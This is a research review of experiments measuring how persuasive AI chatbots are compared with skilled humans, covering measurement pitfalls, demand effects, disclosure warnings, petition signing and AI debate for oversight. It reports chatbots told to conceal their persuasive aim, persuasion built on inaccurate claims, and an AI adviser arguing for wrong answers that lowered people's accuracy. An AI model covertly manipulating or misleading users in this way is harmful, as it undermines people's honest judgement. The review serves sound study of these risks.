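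To find good opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary Prolific users and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which issues to use. Everyone except the randomly recruited laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

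| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect against control (pp) | AI's advantage (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
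| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let returning debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see both how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, an increase that chance could explain. The change looks even smaller in the last two rows of the table, but those rows use different baselines. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the AI's average over three experiments. Compared with the AI in their own experiment, they were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

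Because averages could hide a few gifted individuals, each persuader's effect in the first two experiments was also estimated separately. The best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 below the AI. The method pulls each person's score towards their group's average, because a score based on a couple of dozen conversations is mostly noise, and this makes outstanding scores rarer. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every human were exactly as good as the AI.

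The researchers then limited the AI's speed and reply length. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The constrained version averaged 55 words and waited 92 seconds. With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points.

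The constraint cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and after adjusting for it, there was no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but the drop in how understood they felt was only about half as large. These results suggest that the AI's advantage came from the information it provided. But the experiment changed message length and speed together, so it can't show whether a slow AI with long messages, or a fast one with short messages, would still have had an advantage.

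### What counts as a fair opponent

In these experiments, the AI's advantage ranges from zero to 8.2 points, depending on the opponent and the rules. The question of whether AI is "superhuman" at persuasion therefore can't be answered without specifying both.

The result for the unconstrained AI is more relevant to a campaign deciding whether to replace volunteers with software, because speed is part of what the campaign would be buying. It also matters more for setting a safety threshold, since nobody trying to manipulate the public would impose a 92-second delay. The result for the constrained AI, which only equalled people, is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know whether AI argues better than people per word.

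The human persuaders also worked under restrictions. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers. Typing also slowed the debaters to about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. In a spoken contest, the humans would not have that handicap, and the AI could not deliver 300 words at once. The AI might still win, but we cannot tell from the text experiments. Those experiments also paired strangers, and a friend or a doctor may be far more persuasive than any debater.

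Recruiting professionals does not guarantee a strong baseline. The canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had won the tournament, perhaps because their experience didn't carry over to typed arguments about policy. The researchers therefore tested canvassers on a task closer to their usual work. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

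People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is well established. It is much less certain that the AI was over three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI also had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which earlier research had found effective at getting people to act, whereas the canvassers used their own methods. Giving away part of a small bonus is real behaviour, but it is a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly payment.

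### Comparing models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Control participants watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page.

Their human baseline was a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the advertisement raised the share of supporters by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a fault left participants with a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used an estimate from an earlier study. That study had found an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 when the researchers reweighted it to match the new participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The advertisement is a sensible baseline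 for a campaign that already buys advertisements, but the comparison does not show that AI persuades more per minute of attention, because the typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot.

The second experiment, in November 2025, assigned chatbots to argue against each participant's existing view. Averaged over both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. An earlier Claude model also ranked first in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, but it looks less stable when the results are split by the instructions the models received.

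| Model | Plain instruction to persuade (pp) | Instruction to use information (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first under one instruction and last under the other. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment. The information instruction was the one that had worked best in the 2025 British study. An evaluator who tries only one prompt could easily rank the wrong model first, and the average of two prompts is of little use to someone worried about the worst a model can do.

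Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by having another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggestions for action, such as calling a representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion, while explicit sources and numbers made no detectable difference. This seems to contradict the British finding about factual claims, but chatbots may suggest action mainly to people who already sound convinced, in which case the change of opinion would cause the suggestion, not the reverse. The researchers say that only random assignment of strategies could settle the question.

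### Why the results do not fit on one scale

Claude Sonnet 4.5's headline figure of 18.7 points is about twice the 9.4-point average of the 2025 models, but this does not necessarily mean the model is about twice as persuasive.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison group | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Average rating from 0 to 100 | No persuasive conversation | UK adults of all views |
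| Lin and colleagues, vote choice | Share intending to vote for a candidate | Chatbot for the rival candidate | Supporters of both sides |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Average rating from 0 to 100 | Chat about a neutral subject | UK adults of all views |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Share expressing any support or opposition | Unrelated video or blank page | Only people who disagreed with the chatbot |

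The share of people who support a position and their average rating of it are both reported in percentage points, but the share changes only when someone crosses the midpoint of the scale. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 out of 100 counts as a new supporter, while someone who moves from 10 to 40 does not, even though her rating rose three times as much. People who start out opposed also have more room to move up the scale. In the 2025 British study, the average effect was 15.2 points among them and 9.4 points among all participants.

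In the contest with skilled humans, the size of the AI's advantage depended on how persuasion was measured, even within the same set of conversations. The AI beat the human groups by 4 to 8 points when measured by average ratings. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups, an advantage of 16.5 percentage points for the AI.

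Converting everything to SD units doesn't solve the problem, as the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues shows. For each of its twelve comparisons it calculated

g = (average for AI − average for humans) ÷ SD

with a small correction for sample size. The mean g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which looks like a precise finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive. But about 76 per cent of the variation between the results was more than chance would explain. In some comparisons the AI did better and in others the humans did, and the average describes neither.

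The studies had little in common. One counted how often people gave the quiz answer that the persuader wanted. Others measured support for policies, or how effective a vaccination message seemed. Some participants read a single short text by GPT-3, released in 2020, and others conversed with Claude. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the results in the same unit, but they still measure different things. The choice of outcome can even change whether AI appears to match humans. Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found AI and humans equal on attitudes and behaviour but AI weaker on intentions.

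In a statistical analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the AI model, the subject and whether people had a conversation or read a message together explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies. But the analysis estimated six numbers from twelve results, and by one of those estimates GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

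It is safer to compare a new model with an old one by running both in the same experiment, with the same issues, questions and control group. The old model has to be the exact version tested before. Specifying only "GPT-4o" would not be enough, since its August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8.

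## Whether participants report what the researcher wants

More than 60 years ago, the American psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. He had noticed how helpful his participants were. According to the review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, he found that they believed science was important and tried to advance it by playing the "good subject".

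Participants who want to help the researchers distort a result only if they guess what the researchers hope to find and change their answers to match. Most survey experiments make the hoped-for result hard to guess. In one well-known design, people read about a country that is developing nuclear weapons and say whether the United States should attack it. The researchers want to know whether describing the country as a democracy lowers support for an attack, but each person reads only one version, with or without that detail, and has no particular reason to notice it.

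Participants in a chatbot experiment can guess much more easily what the researchers want. They rate a policy, read several minutes of argument in its favour and rate it again. A participant who wants to help only has to move the slider towards the chatbot's side. She may still misjudge the researchers, because the chatbot's position is clearer to her than theirs. If she knows that a government safety institute is running the study, for example, she might think its researchers hope people will resist persuasion.

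Random assignment does not remove the bias, because the treatment itself gives people the cue. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, break the measured result into parts, which for a chatbot study would be

measured effect = persuasive effect + demand effect in the treated group − demand effect in the control group.

Demand effects in the treated and control groups cancel only if they are equal. A control chat about travel doesn't tell people which answer about the minimum wage would please anyone. If the persuasive conversation really raises support by 5 points, and eagerness to please adds 2 points in the treated group and none in the control group, the researchers will report an effect of 7 points.

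Demand effects are less likely to distort a comparison between two persuasive chatbots that argue for the same side, because both groups get a similar cue about what the researcher wants. The finding that instructions to use facts work better than instructions to tell stories is therefore less exposed to demand effects than the average effect of 9.4 points in the same study. Demand effects could still affect it, because a chatbot that argues more forcefully also makes its aim more obvious.

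### Experiments that reveal the hypothesis

One way to test for demand effects is to make them more likely on purpose. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published designs in five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, and told a random selection of them what the study was for. The designs included the one about nuclear weapons and another in which people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. If people try to help, those who know the hypothesis should confirm it more strongly. The test is therefore

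(treated − control, among people told the aim) − (treated − control, among people not told).

Mummolo and Peterson found no sign that telling participants an experiment's aim increased its effects. In one version of the news experiment, participants who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it, but this did not happen when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Many respondents did not identify the researcher's hypothesis even after reading it. Without any information, 33 per cent picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Stating it explicitly raised that share by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another.

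To find out whether respondents were unwilling or unable to help, Mummolo and Peterson offered some of them a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. Some of these respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where many workers are practised survey takers. Among them, the offer increased the effect by 14 points in the nuclear weapons experiment and by 5 points in a welfare experiment, though the second increase was only borderline significant. The offer made no detectable difference among less attentive respondents supplied by the survey company Qualtrics. Some people can evidently produce the desired result if they have an incentive, which ordinary surveys don't provide.

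Some participants work out the aim without being told. Mummolo and Peterson found that respondents who had correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment showed an effect about 6 points larger in the next experiment than other respondents did. The gap could be due to chance. If it was real and due entirely to demand, it would inflate an average effect by two or three points. That is a small part of the 18-point effects in these surveys, but between a fifth and a third of a 9.4-point persuasive effect.

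Later experiments used Prolific, the site that supplied participants for the large British chatbot study. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants that the researchers expected a higher or lower response than normal. In the first experiment, each person divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those told that the researchers expected generosity, 57 per cent believed this was the hypothesis, compared with 14 per cent of the control group. The participants told this gave 35 cents on average and the control group gave 32, a difference that chance could easily explain.

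The third experiment is most like a chatbot study because it measured how much an intervention changed people's attitudes towards a group, on a 100-point scale. A cue meant to raise the response changed it by −0.1 points (95 per cent interval −1.0 to 0.8). Woodley and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that demand effects in studies like theirs are typically smaller than 0.2 SD. A demand effect of that size could not by itself explain the 0.36 SD that Kalla found after one openly persuasive conversation, but it could explain part of the gap between that figure and the 0.034 SD from eight weeks of covert persuasion.

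Older evidence is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies and found that telling participants the hypothesis moved their answers towards it by 0.21 SD on average. Woodley and colleagues point out that most of these studies tested students in person. The results also varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.89 SD.

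Negative effects can arise when people dislike the hypothesis. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers wanted to show that players of violent video games are more aggressive, and told others that they wanted to show the opposite. They measured aggression by how long a blast of unpleasant noise each person chose to give a fictitious opponent. Playing more was correlated with choosing longer blasts among people who thought the researchers wanted to find no link (0.18), but not among those who thought the researchers wanted to find one (−0.01), because habitual players in that group held back. Committed partisans might respond to a political chatbot in the same way.

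### Why a conversation may be different

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that their likely impact is limited. This is a fair reading of the evidence from short tasks, but there are reasons to hesitate before applying it to chatbots.

Confusion protected the results of Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, because respondents who wanted to give the expected answer had to understand a sentence about the hypothesis, work out which version of the material they had seen, and infer what someone in their position should say. A participant who has spent nine minutes with a chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage doesn't have to work this out. She may also be somewhat reluctant to contradict a chatbot that has been polite and attentive, a reluctance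 that a paragraph of text is unlikely to produce.

Mummolo and Peterson also gave the same information to the treated and control groups, whereas a persuasive chatbot gives its cue only to the treated group. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) came closer to the chatbot case by taking pairs of conditions from classic economic experiments and applying strong cues that pushed the two conditions in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might. The cues never eliminated or reversed a real difference, whether the participants came from a laboratory, Prolific or Mechanical Turk. In the larger online samples, though, they sometimes created a difference where there should have been none. Demand is therefore a poor explanation for a large persuasive effect, but in a big enough study it might make an ineffective chatbot look slightly persuasive.

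### Putting bounds on the bias

Researchers who cannot rule out demand effects can still estimate how much difference they could make. In the method that de Quidt and colleagues propose, some people in each group read that the researchers expect higher answers, and others read that they expect lower ones. The results of a chatbot experiment might look like this:

| Average support | Told to expect higher | Told nothing | Told to expect lower |
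|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| Travel chatbot | 46 | 45 | 44 |

The usual estimate of the persuasive effect is 52 − 45, or 7 points. To find the lowest plausible value, the researcher compares treated people given the downward cue with control people given the upward cue, which gives 50 − 46, or 4 points. The opposite pairing gives the highest, 54 − 44, or 10 points. Even if the study contained some hidden demand, the chatbot still persuaded people, by between 4 and 10 points.

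The calculation assumes that the cues push average answers in the intended direction and are at least as strong as any cue already in the study. Stronger cues make the second assumption more likely to hold, but they also widen the bounds. De Quidt and colleagues tested two strengths of cue in seven experiments with about 19,000 participants, using eleven standard tasks such as sharing or investing money. When they told participants only what they expected, answers under the upward and downward cues differed by 0.13 SD on average. When they told participants they would "do us a favor" by giving more, or less, the difference was about 0.6 SD.

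Suppose these gaps applied to both groups in a chatbot study that found an effect of 0.36 SD, and that the usual estimate lay midway between the bounds. The weaker cues would give bounds of 0.23 and 0.49 SD, so the effect would clearly be positive. The stronger cues would give bounds of −0.24 and 0.96 SD, so the study could not show that the chatbot had persuaded anyone. Bounds that wide would mean only that the method could not rule out such large demand effects, not that they had occurred.

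If an effect is large enough, its direction is clear even with the stronger cues. De Quidt and colleagues had people press two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without payment for each hundred points. The estimated increase in effort from payment was between 0.67 and 0.75 SD with the weaker cues, and between 0.23 and 1.21 SD with the stronger ones.

Researchers can also tell both groups which answer they supposedly want, since a chat about travel doesn't give the control group that cue. In the table, the estimate is 54 − 46 = 8 points if everyone gets the upward cue and 50 − 44 = 6 if everyone gets the downward one. Using the same cue removes the bias only if it replaces whatever people had inferred for themselves and both groups respond to it equally. In the key-pressing task, such estimates came within 10 per cent of the usual estimate.

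The method's assumptions are less likely to hold for political persuasion than for key-pressing. When de Quidt and colleagues had people play a money game first without a cue and then with a strong one, about 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not move and 5 per cent moved the other way. If many more people defied a cue about a political question, the bounds would fail. The method also requires that the cue leave people's honest opinions unchanged. But someone who reads before the conversation that the researchers expect her to agree may argue harder with the chatbot and so be less persuaded. Giving the cue after the conversation, just before the final rating, would avoid most of this problem.

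### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

If participants change their answers mainly to be helpful, clearly telling them the chatbot's goal should move them further towards its position. Three experiments reported in 2026 partly test this, although their main purpose was to find ways to protect people from persuasion.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that used the most effective instruction from the 2025 British study. The conversations covered 60 issues on which that study had found relatively strong effects. Participants understood that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both labelling the chatbot as AI. A third group saw the same labels, and the card also quoted the chatbot's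 instructions, including the position to defend, the method to use and the order to hide its goal.

| Notice | Average change towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

After statistical adjustment, revealing the instructions reduced the change by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. The label made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label added little information, since 98 to 99 per cent of every group, including the one without a label, correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI since 2 August 2026. On this evidence, that notice alone will not make people harder to persuade.

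Everyone in the experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the figures in the table are raw changes and may include some change that would have happened without persuasion. If that accounts for 2 of the 12.6 points, the persuasive effect was 10.6 points, and revealing the instructions removed 6.8 of them, or nearly two thirds. The usual summary, that revealing the instructions cut persuasion by about half, could therefore be an understatement.

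A vaguer warning also reduces persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, using chatbots that mostly argued against each person's starting view. Some participants first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. They estimate that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48 per cent (95 per cent interval 37 to 60). Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally.

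The 48 per cent figure makes the protection sound larger than it was in absolute terms. The reduction averaged 2.1 points, while people without a warning had moved by an average of 8.4 points. These averages weight the two experiments differently, so dividing one by the other does not give 48 per cent.

Warning people or showing them the chatbot's instructions did not make them move further towards its position in any of the three experiments. This counts against the idea that reported persuasion is mostly politeness, but it doesn't rule out some politeness, because the notices could have had two opposite effects. For example, if revealing the instructions increased reported movement by 3 points because people wanted to please the researchers, but reduced real persuasion by 10 points, the researchers would see only a 7-point fall.

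The fall could itself be a demand effect. The card revealed what the campaign wanted, which need not be what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads a warning, talks to the chatbot and then rates the policy again might reasonably guess that the study is about whether warnings work, and try to help by giving the same rating as before.

Some other results suggest real resistance. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They did not rush through the chat, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. But they reported their resistance after giving the final rating, and what they thought the researcher wanted could have shaped those reports as easily as the rating. A better test would show the instructions to some people before the conversation and to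 others only between the conversation and the final rating. Instructions shown afterwards cannot change how people read the arguments during the chat, so if they lowered ratings just as much, resistance during the chat could not be the main explanation.

The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about ordinary persuasion studies. People who saw the chatbot's instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Without the instructions, the chatbot's purpose was less obvious to participants than it is to someone reading the study's design, so fewer of them may have been able to report what the researcher wanted.

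Disclosure does not always make so much difference. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products to shoppers. When a briefing and a "Sponsored" label made the promotion explicit, people chose a sponsored product 55.5 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than without these notices. When the chatbot placed sponsored products first without promoting them, people chose one 26.8 per cent of the time. It is hard to say why the notices had so little effect, because the label told shoppers which products were sponsored, and choosing a product also differs from rating a policy.

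### Real petitions and donations

Demand effects should be weaker when giving the researcher the desired result requires effort or commitment from participants. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments that tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions. The experiments ran in September 2025 and March 2026 and collected 17,950 responses in total from 14,779 UK adults.

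The software assigned each person one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, voting reform and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either urged them to sign or kept to a neutral topic. They then rated both again, and anyone willing to sign could open the petition in a separate window, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Participants could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. The table shows how much more often people acted after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one.

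| Outcome | 2025 (8,000 responses) | 2026 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Kept or directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | Not measured |

In the 2025 experiment, people could also raise money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this result depended heavily on a petition about child poverty and was not significant without it.

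The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In 2025 the researchers combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction. Across these 15 combinations, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. In 2026 they compared eight persuasive strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

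This evidence is limited because correlations calculated from only 15 combinations and eight strategies are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relation remains possible. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, and random error can easily change a ranking when the true differences are small.

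The results for factual information are more informative, because its advantage in changing opinions did not extend to signing. In 2025, instructing the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a mixture of other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In 2026, giving facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but came last for signatures. The most successful strategy let the AI choose among all the others, including helping people plan when and how to act and leading them through a series of small commitments.

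One reason for the mismatch is that the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. People who already cared about the treatment of pigs needed little persuading, but had perhaps never been asked to sign a petition. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' ratings were already too near the top of the scale to rise much, and found that it did not. Political scientists call getting sympathisers to act "mobilisation", and distinguish it from persuading opponents.

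This conflicts with the review of 317 studies, which found that messages ranked similarly whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. That review covered messages in general, while the petition experiments tested chatbots whose instructions were partly designed to prompt action. Until more studies measure both attitudes and behaviour, it is risky to use attitude results to predict which chatbot will get people to act.

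### What behaviour can and cannot check

Signing a petition is harder to dismiss as politeness than moving a slider, because signers give an organisation their name and email address and agree to receive its messages. Control participants were also offered the petition, so the offer alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

But people can still want to please the researcher when their choices have real consequences. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, asking participants for a favour changed how much real money they gave away. In the petition experiments, participants were paid for their time, the AI explicitly asked them to sign, and the form appeared in the same session. Some may have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

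Participants may sign because they find it awkward to refuse the chatbot or because they want to please the researchers. A campaign's chatbot would also ask for signatures, so the awkwardness is part of the effect a campaign would get, whereas the wish to please researchers would be absent outside the study. The experiments cannot separate the two motives. An evaluator could come closer by measuring something people do later and elsewhere, such as whether they unsubscribe from the organisation's emails.

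Behaviour cannot replace opinion measures either. The actions in these experiments required little of participants, and people who will sign a petition may not change how they vote or whether they accept a vaccine. A chatbot can also convince people of something false without leading them to do anything a researcher could count. In the 2026 petition experiment, the factual strategy ranked last of the eight by signatures, but it was one of the best at changing what people thought.

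## Hearing one side or both

The standard chatbot experiment measures how well a chatbot persuades people when nobody argues the other side. Participants rate the policy before an opponent can question a statistic or mention a drawback that the chatbot left out. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbots argue only in favour of immigrants and only against a higher minimum wage. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with elite debaters, but the two never argued against each other in front of the same listener. The AI systems moved their listeners further than the debaters moved theirs, but this doesn't show which would win a direct argument.

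Participants in deliberative polls, which provide balanced briefings, and audiences at Oxford-style debates all hear both sides, so organisers cannot tell how persuasive either side would have been alone.

### Four groups instead of two

Researchers can measure both by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group hears a chatbot argue for a policy, one hears a chatbot argue against it, one hears both, and one chats about something irrelevant. The average ratings afterwards might look like this:

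| | Did not hear the case against | Heard the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Did not hear the case for | 50 | 42 |
| Heard the case for | 60 | 53 |

Hearing only the case for the policy raised support for it by 10 points compared with hearing neither case. Hearing only the case against lowered support by 8 points, and hearing both raised it by 3.

If the effects were additive, each case would have the same effect whether or not people heard the other, and the two together would raise support by 10 − 8 = 2 points. The gap between that prediction and the actual result is the interaction:

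both − for only − against only + neither = 53 − 60 − 42 + 50 = 1.

The supporting chatbot's effect was slightly larger with an opponent than without one. Alone, it raised support by 10 points. Among people who heard the case against, also hearing the case for raised support by 11 points, from 42 to 53. The 3-point figure is the combined effect of both chatbots.

A larger interaction could change which model looks most dangerous. Suppose the supporting chatbot gains its 10 points mainly through claims that an opponent can easily refute, and the group that hears both cases ends at 45 instead of 53. The interaction is then −7, and the chatbot adds only 3 points against an opponent. A rival model that adds 8 points with or without opposition would be more useful to a campaign, but a one-sided test would rank it second. This could well happen in practice, because in the 2025 British experiments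 by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive combination of model and methods also produced many inaccurate claims. No opponent challenged those claims, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have survived a rebuttal.

A small interaction, like the distortion in Solomon's four-group design, takes a very large sample to detect. With a standard deviation of 30 points and the usual 80 per cent chance of detection, a post-only experiment would need about 28,000 people in each group to detect the one-point interaction in the table. If answers before and after had a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier answers by regression would reduce that to about 5,400. The seven-point interaction would need about 580 people per group even without earlier answers, which is well within the range of recent chatbot studies.

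The group that hears both cases has to hear one first, and the order can affect the result. If whichever side speaks second gains 3 points, the group's average would be 56 if the supporting chatbot always went second and 50 if it always went first. Researchers who always put it second would report an interaction of 4 points, of which 3 came from the order. Randomising the order brings the average back to 53, and reporting the two orders separately shows how much speaking second helps.

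The group that hears both cases also spends twice as long listening to arguments. Researchers could equalise the time by adding a neutral conversation to each one-sided group and giving the control group two. They also have to decide whether the chatbots can respond to each other. In separate conversations, the chatbots may make arguments that don't address each other, whereas in a shared conversation each can dispute what the other has just claimed.

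### Earlier research on competing messages

In 1953 the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment on how well persuasion lasts after people hear a counterargument. American high school students heard a recorded programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only supporting arguments, and the other also discussed opposing ones. A week later, half the students in each group heard a second programme that argued the opposite.

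Among students who heard only the first programme, the two versions worked about equally well. The share who moved towards the programme's position exceeded the share who moved away by 64 percentage points for the one-sided version and 69 for the two-sided one. Among those who also heard the second programme, the difference was only 2 points for the one-sided version but still 61 for the two-sided one.

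In the two-sided version, a single persuader chose which objections to raise and how to answer them, so the students who heard it did not hear a real opponent. A campaign could instruct a chatbot to do the same. An evaluator who measured opinion only at the end of the conversation would see little benefit from the instruction and might dismiss it as harmless.

McGuire (1961) likened this kind of preparation to vaccination and studied beliefs that people rarely hear anyone question. He predicted that supporting arguments alone would do little to protect such a belief, but would help when people also read refutations of the arguments against it. He reasoned that people ignore arguments for something that seems obvious until they discover that someone could attack it.

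The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that the strength of a message mattered more than how often people heard it, and that competition between rival messages altered their influence without eliminating it. Their 2010 article *Dynamic Public Opinion* compared rival messages that arrived together with ones that arrived days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When time separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated the information carefully as they received it gave more weight to what they had heard first.

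In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman concluded from a further experiment on the timing and repetition of replies that the best way to answer an opponent depends on the audience. People motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tended to defend them against the reply. This complicates the four-group design, because a result from a single session may not apply to a voter who talks to a chatbot in September and hears the other side in October. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed conspiracy beliefs that a chatbot had induced. This fits the usual pattern, in which the latest message counts most, but the corrections may also have worked because they were true.

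### AI debate against a single adviser

Few experiments have let the same person hear AI advocates for both sides. The clearest examples from 2025 and 2026 come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that a falsehood is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right in about half of the sessions. These experiments ask about facts instead of policies, so they can measure whether people moved towards the truth.

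*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking the virus. From 650 candidates on Prolific, the researchers selected 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds with either one copy of GPT-4o or two opposing copies, during which they could ask questions, and judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

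Judges with mainstream beliefs were right 64.2 per cent of the time before a debate and 71.1 per cent after it. With the single adviser, their accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. The published 15.2-point advantage for debate compares only the final figures, but accounting for the starting figures reduces it only to 14.4 points. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent with the adviser. The final gap of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, and accounting for the starting figures reduces it to 2 points.

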